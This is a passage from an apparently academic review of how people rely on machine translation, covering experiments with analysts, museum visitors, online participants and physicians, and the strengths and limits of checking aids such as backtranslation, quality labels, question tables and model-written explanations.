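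Bad translations can reduce experienced users' accuracy much less. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested 26 American intelligence analysts who regularly use machine translation to sort foreign texts but knew little or no Persian. The analysts read translated Persian comments on news articles, decided which were relevant to a question and identified whom each writer supported or opposed. The 12 analysts who worked with a single modern system identified the writers' attitudes correctly 72.5% of the time when the translation was good and 67.7% when it was bad. Across the whole study, analysts were more often right when they were more confident.

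The two studies don't conflict, because their materials differed. The analysts had whole conversations to read, while the museum messages were single sentences. A wrong translation does less harm when the surrounding text gives the reader other evidence, and the name of an organisation often survives in an otherwise poor translation. The analysts' bad translations had also been produced by real systems, while the museum researchers had paired each misleading error with a picture that made it consequential.

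### Whether people relied from confidence or for lack of a strategy

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people with little Spanish relied on faulty translations because they could not evaluate them, not because they were confident the translations were correct. If so, warning people that machine translation makes mistakes would do little good, because they already suspect it and need a way to check.

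Some of the results fit this explanation. Visitors with less Spanish, who depended more on the English, were less confident in their choices. But the paper gives no average confidence for any group, so "less confident" could still mean fairly confident. And if visitors sensed that something was wrong but didn't know what to do about it, they should have been less sure when the translation was faulty, but their confidence didn't vary with the kind of error.

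The bigger problem is that visitors had to choose a picture. They couldn't decline, look up a word or ask the Spanish speaker what she meant. Someone who thought the translation was only 60% likely to be right would still do best to follow it, just like someone who believed it completely. Visitors' choices therefore showed whether they relied on the translation, but not how much they trusted it.

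Afterwards, visitors reported whether they had relied on intuition, compared the Spanish with the English, or used their knowledge of Spanish. Visitors who knew less Spanish were more likely to report comparing the texts, as were those who had seen misleading errors. For someone who can't read the language, comparing the texts mostly means looking for names and similar-looking words, and this did not keep visitors from the wrong picture.

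The errors had only a small effect on whether visitors would use the tool again. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness averaged 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after awkward wording. Willingness was reliably higher after harmless changes than after the other two kinds of error, but by less than 0.2 points. Every group saw errors, so there is no figure for visitors who saw only good translations. Xiao and colleagues take the result as a sign that suffering the consequences of an error makes people reconsider, but harmless and misleading changes differed by only 0.1 points. Awkward wording, which had no consequences in the game, put visitors off at least as much as the errors that led them to the wrong picture, which agrees with the 2018 pilot.

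### Seeing the source and judging against it

Translation apps usually show the original next to the translation. The museum visitors also saw the Spanish original in every trial, but only those who knew Spanish well could fully use it to check the translation. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, found that showing the source may not be enough even for people who can read it.

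The 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, tried a system called TransLingo. It supposedly translated an English text into Chinese and back into English so that they could compare the result with the original, but the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance. Some participants saw simple stories that ChatGPT had written for primary school children. Others saw passages from an old English translation of the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, with sentences averaging 72 words.

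Each text had two renderings. GPT-4 produced the readable one by paraphrasing the original to make it as easy as possible. A researcher produced the faithful one by restoring content that the paraphrase had dropped or simplified. The researchers measured each rendering's overlap with its source as the share of all content words in the two texts that appeared in both. For the simple stories, overlap was 0.38 for the readable rendering and 0.71 for the faithful one. For the Marcus Aurelius passages, the figures were 0.14 and 0.45.

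Participants rated the overall quality of each translation, compared with the original, from 1 to 7. For the simple stories, the faithful rendering scored 5.85 and the readable one 5.27. For Marcus Aurelius, the scores were 5.23 and 5.21, although the readable rendering had again lost much more of the original. Trust in the system was also higher after the faithful rendering of the stories (7.43 out of 10, against 6.70), with no reliable difference for the harder texts.

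To judge a translation against its source, a reader has to understand both and remember enough of each to notice what is missing. Someone who gets lost halfway through a 72-word sentence can't tell which of its ideas the paraphrase left out. Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that the reader has the evidence but can't use it. Someone who doesn't know the source language can't understand even a simple source text, so they have this problem with every translation.

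Readers of Marcus Aurelius may instead have noticed that ideas were missing but accepted this because they could follow the text. A single rating of overall quality can't show whether readers missed the omissions or didn't mind them. Both renderings were also far easier to read than the original, which may have made the difference between them seem minor. The estimate for the complex texts is imprecise, and is consistent with a preference of about 0.4 points in either direction.

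The design has weaknesses too. It included only two texts at each level, and the simple and complex texts differed in genre, age and style as well as difficulty. The researchers tested the two renderings in separate periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when people's expectations of AI were changing. But a general change in expectations would probably have affected both kinds of text, so it doesn't easily explain why the faithful rendering did better only with the stories.

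For the simple stories, readers preferred the more faithful version, even though the other was easier to read. These readers cared about accuracy, at least when they could judge it, whereas the 2018 pilot might suggest that people care about style and not much about accuracy.

### Learning from feedback

A better test of reliance lets people reject a translation but imposes a penalty for doing so. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, did this with 45 people recruited online. Most were proficient in English, and their knowledge of French varied. They worked through 16 short French recordings, each with a multiple-choice question about its content. Whisper, a speech-translation system from 2022, had translated the recordings into English sentence by sentence.

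A small language model, rather than the participants, answered the questions from the English text, so that nobody could rely on general knowledge. The participants decided which sentences to accept and which to send for professional retranslation, which replaced the machine's sentence with a correct one. They aimed to give the model a passage good enough for it to answer the question.

A correct answer earned 12 points if the participant had requested no retranslations. Each sentence retranslated reduced the reward by that sentence's share of the passage, so with four sentences, one request left 9 points, two left 6, and four left none. Participants lost 6 points if they overlooked an error that made the model answer wrongly. The best policy was therefore to replace the sentence whose error affected the answer and leave harmless errors in place.

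The researchers chose 11 of the 16 passages because translation errors made the model's answer wrong. Somebody who accepted everything would get five answers right and finish with $5 \times 12 - 11 \times 6 = -6$ points. Somebody who replaced everything would get all 16 right and finish with zero. As a rough benchmark, suppose that every passage had four sentences and each faulty passage had one error that made the answer wrong. A perfect player would then score $5 \times 12 + 11 \times 9 = 159$. A player who picked two sentences at random each time would average 30 points, with 66% of the answers right. The participants averaged 45 points and 68%, so they used their requests somewhat better than a random player but were still far from knowing where the errors were.

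Participants' scores and accuracy tended to rise over the 16 questions, and the gap between each score and the best possible one shrank. The gains came from people with intermediate or fluent French. Fluent speakers did well from the start, and intermediate speakers improved fastest. Among people with basic French, scores tended to fall over the game. They sent more and more sentences for retranslation to avoid the penalty, which made their answers safer but used up the reward.

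The kind of feedback probably explains much of this. A player who loses six points learns that one of the accepted sentences contained a serious error, but not which one. A player with reasonable French may remember a sentence whose English didn't match what they heard. A player with little French could suspect any of them, so the only obvious lesson is to ask for help more often.

Participants learned some warning signs much more easily than others. They improved most on incomplete or unnatural English and on errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. Users with basic or intermediate French already did comparatively well on names and rare words at the start. The hardest sign to learn was the topic. Most of the faulty passages were about sport and most of the sound ones about science, and participants knew these were the two topics. Distrusting the sport passages would have helped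 even participants with no French, but they seem to have made little use of this rule. They had not developed what Lee and See call specificity, which here would mean trusting the system on one subject and not on another.

The researchers also compared two kinds of help. A third of the participants saw Whisper's written transcript of the French, a third saw highlights on words that a program had marked as likely errors, and the rest saw neither. The table gives the average final score, with the accuracy of the answers and the number of people in brackets.

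| French | No help | Transcript | Highlighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 39.6 (64%, 5 people) | 34.0 (61%, 4) | 41.8 (69%, 4) |
| Intermediate | 30.0 (60%, 5) | 56.7 (71%, 6) | 34.1 (71%, 7) |
| Fluent | 71.0 (70%, 5) | 54.2 (70%, 5) | 43.0 (69%, 4) |
| All | 46.9 (65%, 15) | 49.8 (68%, 15) | 38.5 (70%, 15) |

Highlights produced the most correct answers and the lowest scores, because people often sent off any sentence with a highlight, whether or not the error mattered for the question. Han and colleagues regard this as over-reliance. They consider the transcript more useful for learning how the system fails, since it can show that Whisper transcribed a word incorrectly. The transcript seemed to help intermediate speakers a great deal, but fluent speakers scored lower with it, perhaps because they read it instead of listening to the recording.

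These groups are very small. The transcript's overall advantage over no help is 2.9 points, about what three of the 15 people would add by each rescuing one more passage. The benefit for intermediate speakers was statistically significant, but the test compared six people with five. Without help, people with basic French scored higher than intermediate speakers, which is hard to explain except by chance.

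The link between French and good judgement is also partly circular. The researchers first grouped people by their own descriptions of their French, then moved some into a higher or lower group according to how closely their ratings of translations matched an automatic score. People could therefore count as better at French because they judged translations well. The highlights also had an artificial advantage, because the program that produced them had access to a correct English version, which no ordinary user would have.

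Even this imperfect feedback is more than most users get. Serious errors were also far more frequent in the game than a user would normally encounter. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained a fatal error, so players had many examples to learn from in a short session. If only one sheet in 50 were bad, a nurse could use the software for months without seeing a failure, even with perfect feedback.

### Fluency as a cue when most output is fluent

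People in these experiments judged translations by their meaning when they could, and otherwise used the wording as a clue. Museum visitors with strong Spanish rated all three kinds of error below correct translations, and readers of the simple English stories preferred the faithful version to the easier one. For people who can't judge the meaning, the usefulness of fluency as a clue depends on how often bad translations also read badly.

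Let $p$ be the share of translations that are bad, $d$ the share of bad ones that read awkwardly, and $f$ the share of good ones that read awkwardly. If a reader rejects everything awkward, the chance that a translation they accept is bad is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{reads well}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, 10% of an older system's translations are bad. Of the bad ones, 80% read awkwardly, as do 10% of the good ones. If a reader rejects the awkward translations, 2.4% of the rest are bad. In a newer system, only 3% of translations are bad, but just 20% of those read awkwardly, along with 1% of the good ones. If the reader rejects the awkward translations here, the share of bad ones among the rest is also 2.4%.

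The newer system is better in other ways. The careful reader now rejects about 16 translations in a thousand instead of 170, and the risk for a reader who ignores the wording falls from 10% to 3%. But the careful reader is no safer than before when acting on a translation that reads well. Checking the wording now removes only about a fifth of the risk, down from three quarters.

Some evidence suggests that systems have moved in this direction. Martindale's doctoral dissertation, *When Good MT Goes Bad*, found that early neural systems were more prone to fluent but inadequate output than the statistical systems they replaced. Improving a system's overall quality, for example by adapting it to its subject matter, reduced these errors. So $d$ and $p$ may both fall, and whether a careful reader ends up safer depends on which falls faster. None of these experiments measured that for the language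 models people use now.

Whether people notice errors probably also depends on the language. Someone who reads Somali can tell from invented words like those Jue found that a translation is wrong, but the Spanish instruction about the kidney medicine had no such sign of an error.

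## Experiments on tools that help users check

Xiao and colleagues concluded that museum visitors who knew little Spanish followed faulty translations because they had no strategy for evaluating them. Developers have tried to provide such a strategy through five kinds of aid, most of which are for people sending translated messages.

### How each aid works

The simplest tool is backtranslation. The sender can use a free app to translate the output back into their own language, then compare the result with what they wrote.

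A quality-estimation model takes the original and the translation and predicts how good the translation is, usually as a single number. The sender doesn't have to compare anything, but a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the problem is a clumsy word or a wrong dose. Some of these models also highlight the words they predict to be wrong, coloured by severity. The highlights normally appear on the translation, so the sender learns that a Spanish word may be wrong but not what the word means.

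A language model can write a short assessment of the translation in the sender's language. It can identify an error and suggest a correction, but the sender cannot check either.

Question-and-answer tables are more elaborate. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) proposed a method in which a language model breaks the original into short facts, a second program discards any that contradict the original, and a language model writes questions about the rest. The language model then answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a backtranslation of the output. For the sentence "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold", one question would be what kind of symptoms some patients have. If the translation had turned "mild" into "severe", the table would show "very mild symptoms" beside "severe symptoms", and the sender could decide whether the difference mattered.

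The method could have taken the second answer directly from the foreign text, but this worked less well in tests. The tables therefore depend on backtranslation, and if the backtranslation hides an error, the two answers will match. Ki and colleagues thought a good system was unlikely to hide errors and would at worst add false alarms.

### Four outcomes of a backtranslation

A backtranslation involves two translations, and either can go wrong.

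| Outcome | Original | Translation | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passes right | The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak | Reasonable Russian | The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak |
| Forward error exposed | after 30 hours of operation | Finnish for "after 300 hours of operation" | after 300 hours of operation |
| False alarm | Select this link to look at our home page | Acceptable Italian | Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page |
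| Forward error hidden | tit for tat | *melharuco para o tat*, which is meaningless in Portuguese | tit for tat |

The Russian, Italian and Portuguese examples come from *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005), which ran them through free online systems of the time. The Finnish example comes from a tractor implement's manual, and a researcher deliberately changed the number in it. The last column shows what a faithful translation back would produce.

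The sender sees only the original and the backtranslation, so they can't tell a hidden error from a sound translation, or a false alarm from a real error. Even two human translators wouldn't reproduce the original word for word, so the sender must also decide which differences matter. "The spirit wishes" is odd but harmless, whereas "300" for "30" would make a farmer wait ten times too long to service a machine.

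A false alarm makes the sender rewrite the message or call an interpreter needlessly. An error the check fails to reveal is more dangerous, because a sender who was unsure about a bad translation may now send it with confidence.

### Why it matters which system translates back

People usually use the same system to translate in both directions, which makes hidden errors more likely. If a system wrongly pairs an English word with a Portuguese one, it may apply the same pairing in reverse and restore the English. Somers found a similar effect in whole sentences that older systems couldn't analyse. The systems translated these word for word, and translating the jumbled result back recovered many of the original words. Across 20 combinations of text and system, the quality of the translation and that of the backtranslation were uncorrelated on one standard measure of word overlap (−0.04) but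 had a correlation of 0.61 on another measure. Both measures give credit for matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, so a human reader might have noticed more of the failures.

Current language models rarely translate word for word, but when a sentence is translated and then translated back, errors in the two directions can still cancel out. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) used each of 53 models to translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. They acknowledge that this method can't rule out cancelling errors or show which direction caused a visible one. They also cite later studies in which round-trip quality correlated with human ratings of one-way translations. Backtranslation is therefore a reasonable way to compare systems on average, but a sender needs to know whether a particular sentence was translated correctly.

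Using a different system to translate the text back should help, since it is less likely to share the first system's mistakes. But Oksanen (2026) found in *INVAR-Agri*, which used farm machinery manuals, that this isn't a complete remedy. He planted 5,332 errors in existing translations into 24 languages and had a small language model translate them back into English. He then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test.

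Before training, the backtranslations hid only 3% of the errors in which "must" had become "should" or "may". After training, they hid 62%. One original read "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." The Estonian version was altered so that "must" became "should", but the trained model translated it back into English as "must". The model had learned the usual English wording of such manuals and reproduced it instead of translating the Estonian accurately. It hid more of these errors in passages that resembled its training text, but still hid over a third in new passages.

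Training raised the backtranslations' standard quality scores, from 80.0 to 84.9 on one common scale, so someone choosing a system by its scores would have picked the one that was worse at exposing errors. The type of error also mattered, since the trained model still showed 93% of altered numbers. Oksanen tested one small model on one company's manuals and used automatic rules instead of human reviewers, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital using a large commercial system. But a hospital that trained a translation system on its own leaflets and then used it for backtranslation could have the same problem.

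Backtranslation catches many real errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by how much of the original wording was lost when they were translated back. Reviewing the worst 20% would have caught 67% of the major errors, compared with 20% for a random selection. A simpler score, based partly on how unusual the Pali text was, caught slightly more (147 errors against 139), and most were the same ones. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, so these rates won't carry over to everyday text.

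### More confidence, but not better translations

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment on whether backtranslation helps people write messages that translate well. In it, 52 English speakers filled in web forms in Czech or Estonian. Each form showed a request in English, such as a note to a hotel. Participants typed it in their own words, watched the translation appear, and could rephrase the English until they were satisfied. They then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5.

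For each form, the software randomly switched three aids on or off: backtranslation, red highlights on English words that might have been mistranslated, and suggested paraphrases. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the results. Backtranslation raised confidence by about 0.6 points but made no reliable difference to overall quality, which averaged between 4.12 and 4.26 out of 5 for every combination of aids.

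Rephrasing the English sometimes helped. In "I teach my son English", the Czech system had translated "English" as "Englishman", and one participant fixed the error by changing it to "English language". But another participant changed "has expired" to "out of date", and the Czech then described an identity card as obsolete. When participants revised a message with only backtranslation to help them, the final translation matched their typed English better by 0.33 points, but their English matched the original request less well by 0.24 points, which cancelled most of the benefit. Some of that decline may only reflect strict raters marking down harmless rewording.

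The extra confidence may have been justified, because most of the translations were good and participants may have started out too doubtful. The experiment also left little room for improvement. More worryingly, confidence had almost no relation to quality across the whole study (a correlation of 0.14). Participants were as confident with a fast Czech system as with a slower one that produced better translations, perhaps because they enjoyed the quick responses. So they were poor at telling which translations to trust. The experiment did not test whether backtranslation helped with this, since participants were trying to produce good translations rather than pick out bad ones.

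The quality-estimation model that produced the highlights was poor at finding wrong words, even for its time. Participants who had only the highlights to help them reported the lowest confidence of any group, at 2.84. All these systems are now several generations old.

### Four aids compared

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki and colleagues asked people to accept or reject translations instead of improving them. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations of sentences from COVID-19 guidance. They decided whether each was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first, and rated their confidence. They then saw an aid and answered again. Each participant had the same kind of aid throughout, with 18 people per group.

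Google Translate produced the backtranslations. The tables, made with the AskQE method, showed matching answers in orange and differing answers in blue. The language model Llama 3 wrote the explanations, which assessed the translation in under three sentences and did not advise whether to share it. Highlights marked suspected errors in the Spanish as minor, major or critical. The experiment did not include numerical quality scores, which Mehandru and colleagues compared with backtranslation in their study of physicians.

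| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Bad translations accepted after | Good translations rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 31% | 15% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 38% | 20% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 32% | 29% |
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 45% | 25% |

The improvement was statistically significant for every aid except highlights. The group using question tables made the best final decisions, but it had also started out ahead. Accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points with tables and by 11.3 with backtranslation, so the experiment is not evidence that tables help more. (The paper's figures of 16.1% and 18.7% for these gains are relative to the starting accuracy.) The tables are built from backtranslations, so their main advantage may be the convenience of directing the reader to particular differences.

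The advantage of tables over explanations is also less certain than the paper's significance test suggests. The reported standard errors match what you would get by treating each group's 360 decisions as independent, but only 18 people made them, and someone who is good at spotting errors will tend to do well on all 20 items. The paper also gives wider 95% intervals for final accuracy, 68% to 85% for tables and 63% to 76% for explanations, which overlap considerably.

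No group looked at each translation twice without a tool, so some of the improvement could have come from a second chance to think. Probably not much of it did, since people with highlights also had a second chance and gained only 5.4 points.

Participants rated the explanations, tables and backtranslations equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, but the explanations improved their decisions only about half as much as the other two. One participant wrote that the explanations "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People who had tables or backtranslations more often described comparing the texts and reaching their own conclusions. Highlights scored 3.83 for helpfulness, and participants found them the most mentally tiring. One complained that the highlights didn't show what the marked words meant. Players of the later speech-translation game could read the highlighted English text but still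 had trouble telling which errors mattered.

### Changing one's mind and accepting a bad translation

The figures for changed decisions help explain why explanations did less good.

| Aid | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 18.9% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Backtranslation | 18.9% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Explanation | 19.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
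| Highlights | 14.4% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

(The paper's counts of changed decisions don't match its accuracy figures exactly, but the differences are small.)

People corrected almost the same number of mistakes with tables, backtranslations and explanations (68, 68 and 69 out of 360 decisions). Explanations did worse because they led people to abandon 48 correct decisions, compared with 28 for tables and 26 for backtranslations.

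Ki and colleagues define over-reliance as changing a right judgment to a wrong one. By that definition, explanations caused the most over-reliance, with 48 cases. In 31 of them, the participant first accepted a good translation and then rejected it, relying too much on the explanation and too little on the translation. In the other 17, the participant switched to accepting a bad translation.

If over-reliance means accepting a bad translation, the order changes. People with explanations accepted 32% of the bad translations, about the same as people with tables and fewer than the 38% accepted by people with backtranslations. Explanations seem to have made people more suspicious of all translations, so they caught more bad ones but also rejected more good ones. That might be acceptable to a hospital worried mainly about dangerous errors, but not to an aid organisation trying to get routine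 information out quickly.

Before seeing any aid, participants accepted 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones, so they could partly tell good translations from bad even without knowing Spanish. They may have noticed familiar-looking words, numbers or missing text, though they weren't asked about this. They also leaned towards accepting, which partly explains why they did better on good translations than on bad ones. With an aid, every group still did worse on bad translations, although the gap nearly disappeared for those given explanations. People given question tables would still have sent their neighbour almost a third of the bad translations.

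### Planted errors and an even split

Ki and colleagues took the bad translations in this experiment from a set in which GPT-4o had inserted errors into human translations, so they were not ordinary machine output. Of the ten bad items, six changed the meaning, two left out text, one added information, and one made a word stronger or weaker. The good items were either unaltered or had small faults such as a misspelling.

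This design favours backtranslation. When a sender uses one app in both directions, the app can reverse its own mistake on the way back, which restores the original English and hides the error. Google Translate hadn't made the errors in this experiment, so it had no such mistakes to reverse. Each sentence also had at most one deliberate error, and most of the errors were plain changes of meaning that a user could spot by comparing two English sentences.

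Serious errors can be much harder to tell from trivial ones when they occur naturally than when researchers plant them. The AskQE paper measured how far the answers from the original and the backtranslation overlapped, from 0 to 1. With planted errors, overlap averaged 0.82 when the only error was a spelling mistake and 0.50 when the meaning had changed. The researchers also tested the method on biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked naturally occurring errors. There, overlap averaged 0.74 when the most serious error was trivial and 0.69 when it was critical, so the scores barely distinguished the two.

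In a simulation on those biomedical texts, a program that accepted or rejected translations by this overlap agreed with the professionals 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a score from backtranslation alone. A cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if about five answers differed, agreed 74.2% of the time. The texts had an average of 3.4 questions each, so this rule must have accepted nearly all the translations, and the overlap program was probably little better than accepting almost everything. Rejecting translations after about one differing answer gave only 42.2% agreement, because many acceptable translations also produced a difference. People may judge those differences better than a program, since they can see that two answers mean the same thing.

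Bilingual people don't always agree on what is safe to share. Five of them rated 40 translations, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers kept 20 items on which agreement was high. All five raters approved the good items, but on average one in five would also have shared the bad ones. Some of the participants' "mistakes" on bad items therefore matched the opinion of someone who could read the Spanish. Leaving out the more disputed translations also made the task clearer than it would be in practice.

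Half of the 20 translations were bad, a far higher share than most senders would encounter. To estimate the effect of a lower share, suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a wait counts as a loss of 1 and a harmful error as a loss of 50. Suppose also that people with question tables would still accept 31.3% of bad translations and reject 15.2% of good ones. For 1,000 translations from the better system, of which 1% are harmful, they would lose about 314 with the tables and about 515 without them, which is no better than the 500 they would lose by using every translation unchecked.

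With the worse system, where 10% of translations are harmful, people with tables would lose about 1,770, compared with only 1,000 if they waited for an interpreter every time. The estimate for the better system may be too optimistic, because people would probably become less watchful if bad translations were rare.

### Asking a model where the errors are

Someone using a language model can ask it how confident it is in a translation. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested whether the answers are useful. They used translations by two openly available models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Human annotators had already marked the errors.

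The researchers used five prompts to ask each model about its own translations, without telling it that they were its own. In one prompt, they asked for a list of doubtful passages. In the other four, they asked for either a number from 0 to 1 or a label from "very uncertain" to "very certain", for each word or for each token (the short fragments in which a model processes text).

The answers were only slightly better than chance at locating errors. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong words without flagging many correct ones. The five methods averaged between 0.10 and 0.17, compared with about 0.05 for random labels. A method that found 17% of the errors, and whose flags were right 17% of the time, would score 0.17. The probabilities that the models had assigned to their own words were about as poor a guide to where the errors were.

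Some methods were much better calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence roughly matched how often the words were correct. With word-by-word labels, Llama's confidence was off by an average of 9 percentage points. But most words in a translation are correct, so a model can be well calibrated by expressing high confidence in nearly all of them. The labels had poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms, because they did little to show which words were wrong. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

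Newer models still have trouble with the related task of judging whether a sentence contains a grammar or spelling mistake. Burkert and colleagues tested models released up to June 2026 on sentences in 30 languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and the models mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. This shows that a model can translate well into a language and still be a poor judge of text in it. It doesn't measure how well the models would spot a wrong dose, because linguists had chosen the sentences to be as difficult as possible and a grammar mistake is often harmless.

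Training a model to find errors works better, at least on errors like those in its training. Oksanen also trained the small model to read the English manual and the translation together and report any difference. Excluding missing conditions, the share of planted errors it detected rose from 22% to 90%, and it flagged only 3% of unaltered text. Oksanen then checked 20 of its warnings about real Finnish translations, and 19 were false. In about half of those, the model had mistaken an ordinary Finnish way of saying "must" for "should".

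The trained checker also missed every change from "Nm", a unit of tightening force, to "N". A simple program that compared numbers and units caught all of these changes, though it also flagged harmless differences in how numbers were written. A sender can do some of this checking without a tool. If the translation writes numbers with the same digits as the original, a doctor who reads no Spanish can still see that 30 has become 300.

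## An experiment with physicians and discharge instructions

Ki and colleagues tested lay people, who were deciding for an imaginary neighbour. Mehandru and colleagues had earlier asked 65 physicians to make the same decision, using sentences such as the epilepsy diagnosis that Google Translate turned into "seizure of seizure". The aid that gave the physicians the better overall score also led them to accept more of the dangerous translations.

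### The sentences and the decision

The researchers took 28 sentences from six emergency department notes written between 2016 and 2021. They favoured complicated sentences and words with several meanings, which Google Translate was likely to get wrong. Three bilingual physicians then judged whether each Chinese translation conveyed the meaning of the English, and how much harm it could do to a patient. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Six carried a moderate clinical risk, two a high risk and one a life-threatening risk.

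None of the 65 physicians in the experiment knew Chinese. Nearly half saw patients with limited English every day, and about three in ten used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month.

Each physician first decided, without help, whether to give each of the 28 translations to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same 28 again with one of two aids, assigned at random. For 35 physicians, the aid was a backtranslation, also by Google Translate. The other 30 saw a label from a quality-estimation model, which rated the translation as consistent with the original, as keeping most of its meaning, or as keeping only some and missing significant parts.

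### Better scores with labels, fewer dangerous errors with backtranslation

With quality labels, average confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6, on a scale where 100 means being right every time with full confidence. With backtranslation, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These scores are low, since handing over all 28 translations with full confidence would have scored 7.1.

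The labels may have made physicians more confident, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If their decisions had been no better, their average confidence would have had to rise by 75%, for example from 2.8 to 4.9, to raise the score from 11.2 to 19.6.

The ranking of the two aids reversed on dangerous sentences. The table gives the share of physicians who decided correctly on each of seven sentences when shown each aid. For the first six, the correct decision was to withhold the translation.

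| Instruction | Clinical risk | Backtranslation | Quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics, with doses and times | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting was due to a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
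| Norco for pain, but no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

On the six riskier sentences, physicians with backtranslation were right 87% of the time on average, compared with 46% for those with labels. These six include every translation rated high-risk or life-threatening but only half of the moderate ones, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. The gap may therefore be somewhat narrower across all nine risky sentences, though Mehandru and colleagues report a significant advantage for backtranslation there too.

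Most physicians got the painkiller warning wrong, 69% of those with backtranslation and 77% of those with labels. The paper gives the sentence's risk rating but not whether its translation was adequate, so it is unclear which mistake they made. The natural reading is that the translation was faulty and they accepted it, in which case the backtranslation probably looked close enough to the English to reassure those who saw it. If the translation was adequate, they rejected a usable warning.

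### How the quality labels failed

The model behind the labels, a 2021 version of COMET, gives each translation a score between −1 and 1. The researchers turned these scores into labels using one bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated consultations. Translations scoring above 0.101 received the best label and those below 0.072 the worst, so a difference of about 0.03 could move a translation from the best label to the worst.

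| Label | Adequate | Inadequate | Moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the original | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Keeps most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Keeps only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The model rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the original, and a physician who believed the label had no reason to withhold them. The middle label, which covered five risky translations, including both high-risk ones, did more harm. Even with this label, 47% of physicians would have handed over the antibiotic instruction, and 63% would have handed over the sentence about the knee. A fifth would have handed over the epilepsy diagnosis, which had the worst label.

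A physician who handed over only the translations with the best label would have decided correctly on 19 of the 28 (68%) and withheld seven of the nine risky ones. The physicians seem to have done worse, so the failure was partly in how they read the labels. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found similar resistance to AI advice in more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right.

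Mehandru and colleagues also asked the physicians what they would want from such a tool. The most common requests were for three things the labels did not offer: a plain verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter in medicine.

### Telling bad from good, or refusing more

A physician who withheld all 28 translations would have caught every dangerous error, but would also have withheld 15 good translations and been right only 46% of the time. A high catch rate on bad translations therefore does not prove that someone can tell them from good ones.

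Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on unclear evidence, separates these two things. Let $H$ be the share of bad translations that a person withholds and $F$ the share of good ones. The theory converts each share into a position on a bell curve, written $z$, and combines them in two ways:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Discrimination, $d'$, is zero when a person withholds good and bad translations equally often, and rises as the person gets better at telling the two apart. Bias, $c$, is negative for someone inclined to withhold translations and positive for someone inclined to hand them over. Becoming more cautious lowers $c$ without changing $d'$. In Guo and colleagues' terms, poor discrimination causes discrimination loss, and the wrong bias causes reliance loss.

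Mehandru and colleagues don't report $F$ as a number, only that the label group scored higher on adequate translations and the backtranslation group on inadequate ones. But the overall scores allow a rough estimate. Suppose that confidence averaged 4 out of 5, whether people were right or wrong. The backtranslation group's score of 8.6 then corresponds to about 15.5 correct decisions out of 28, and the label group's 19.6 to about 17.4. Suppose also that each group withheld all 13 inadequate translations at the rate it achieved on the six in the table. That accounts for 11.3 of the backtranslation group's correct decisions and 6.0 of the label group's. The rest would have come from handing over adequate translations, about 4.2 of the 15 with backtranslation and 11.4 with labels.

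| | Bad translations withheld | Good translations withheld | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with backtranslation | 87% | 72% | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Physicians with labels | 46% | 24% | 0.6 | +0.4 |
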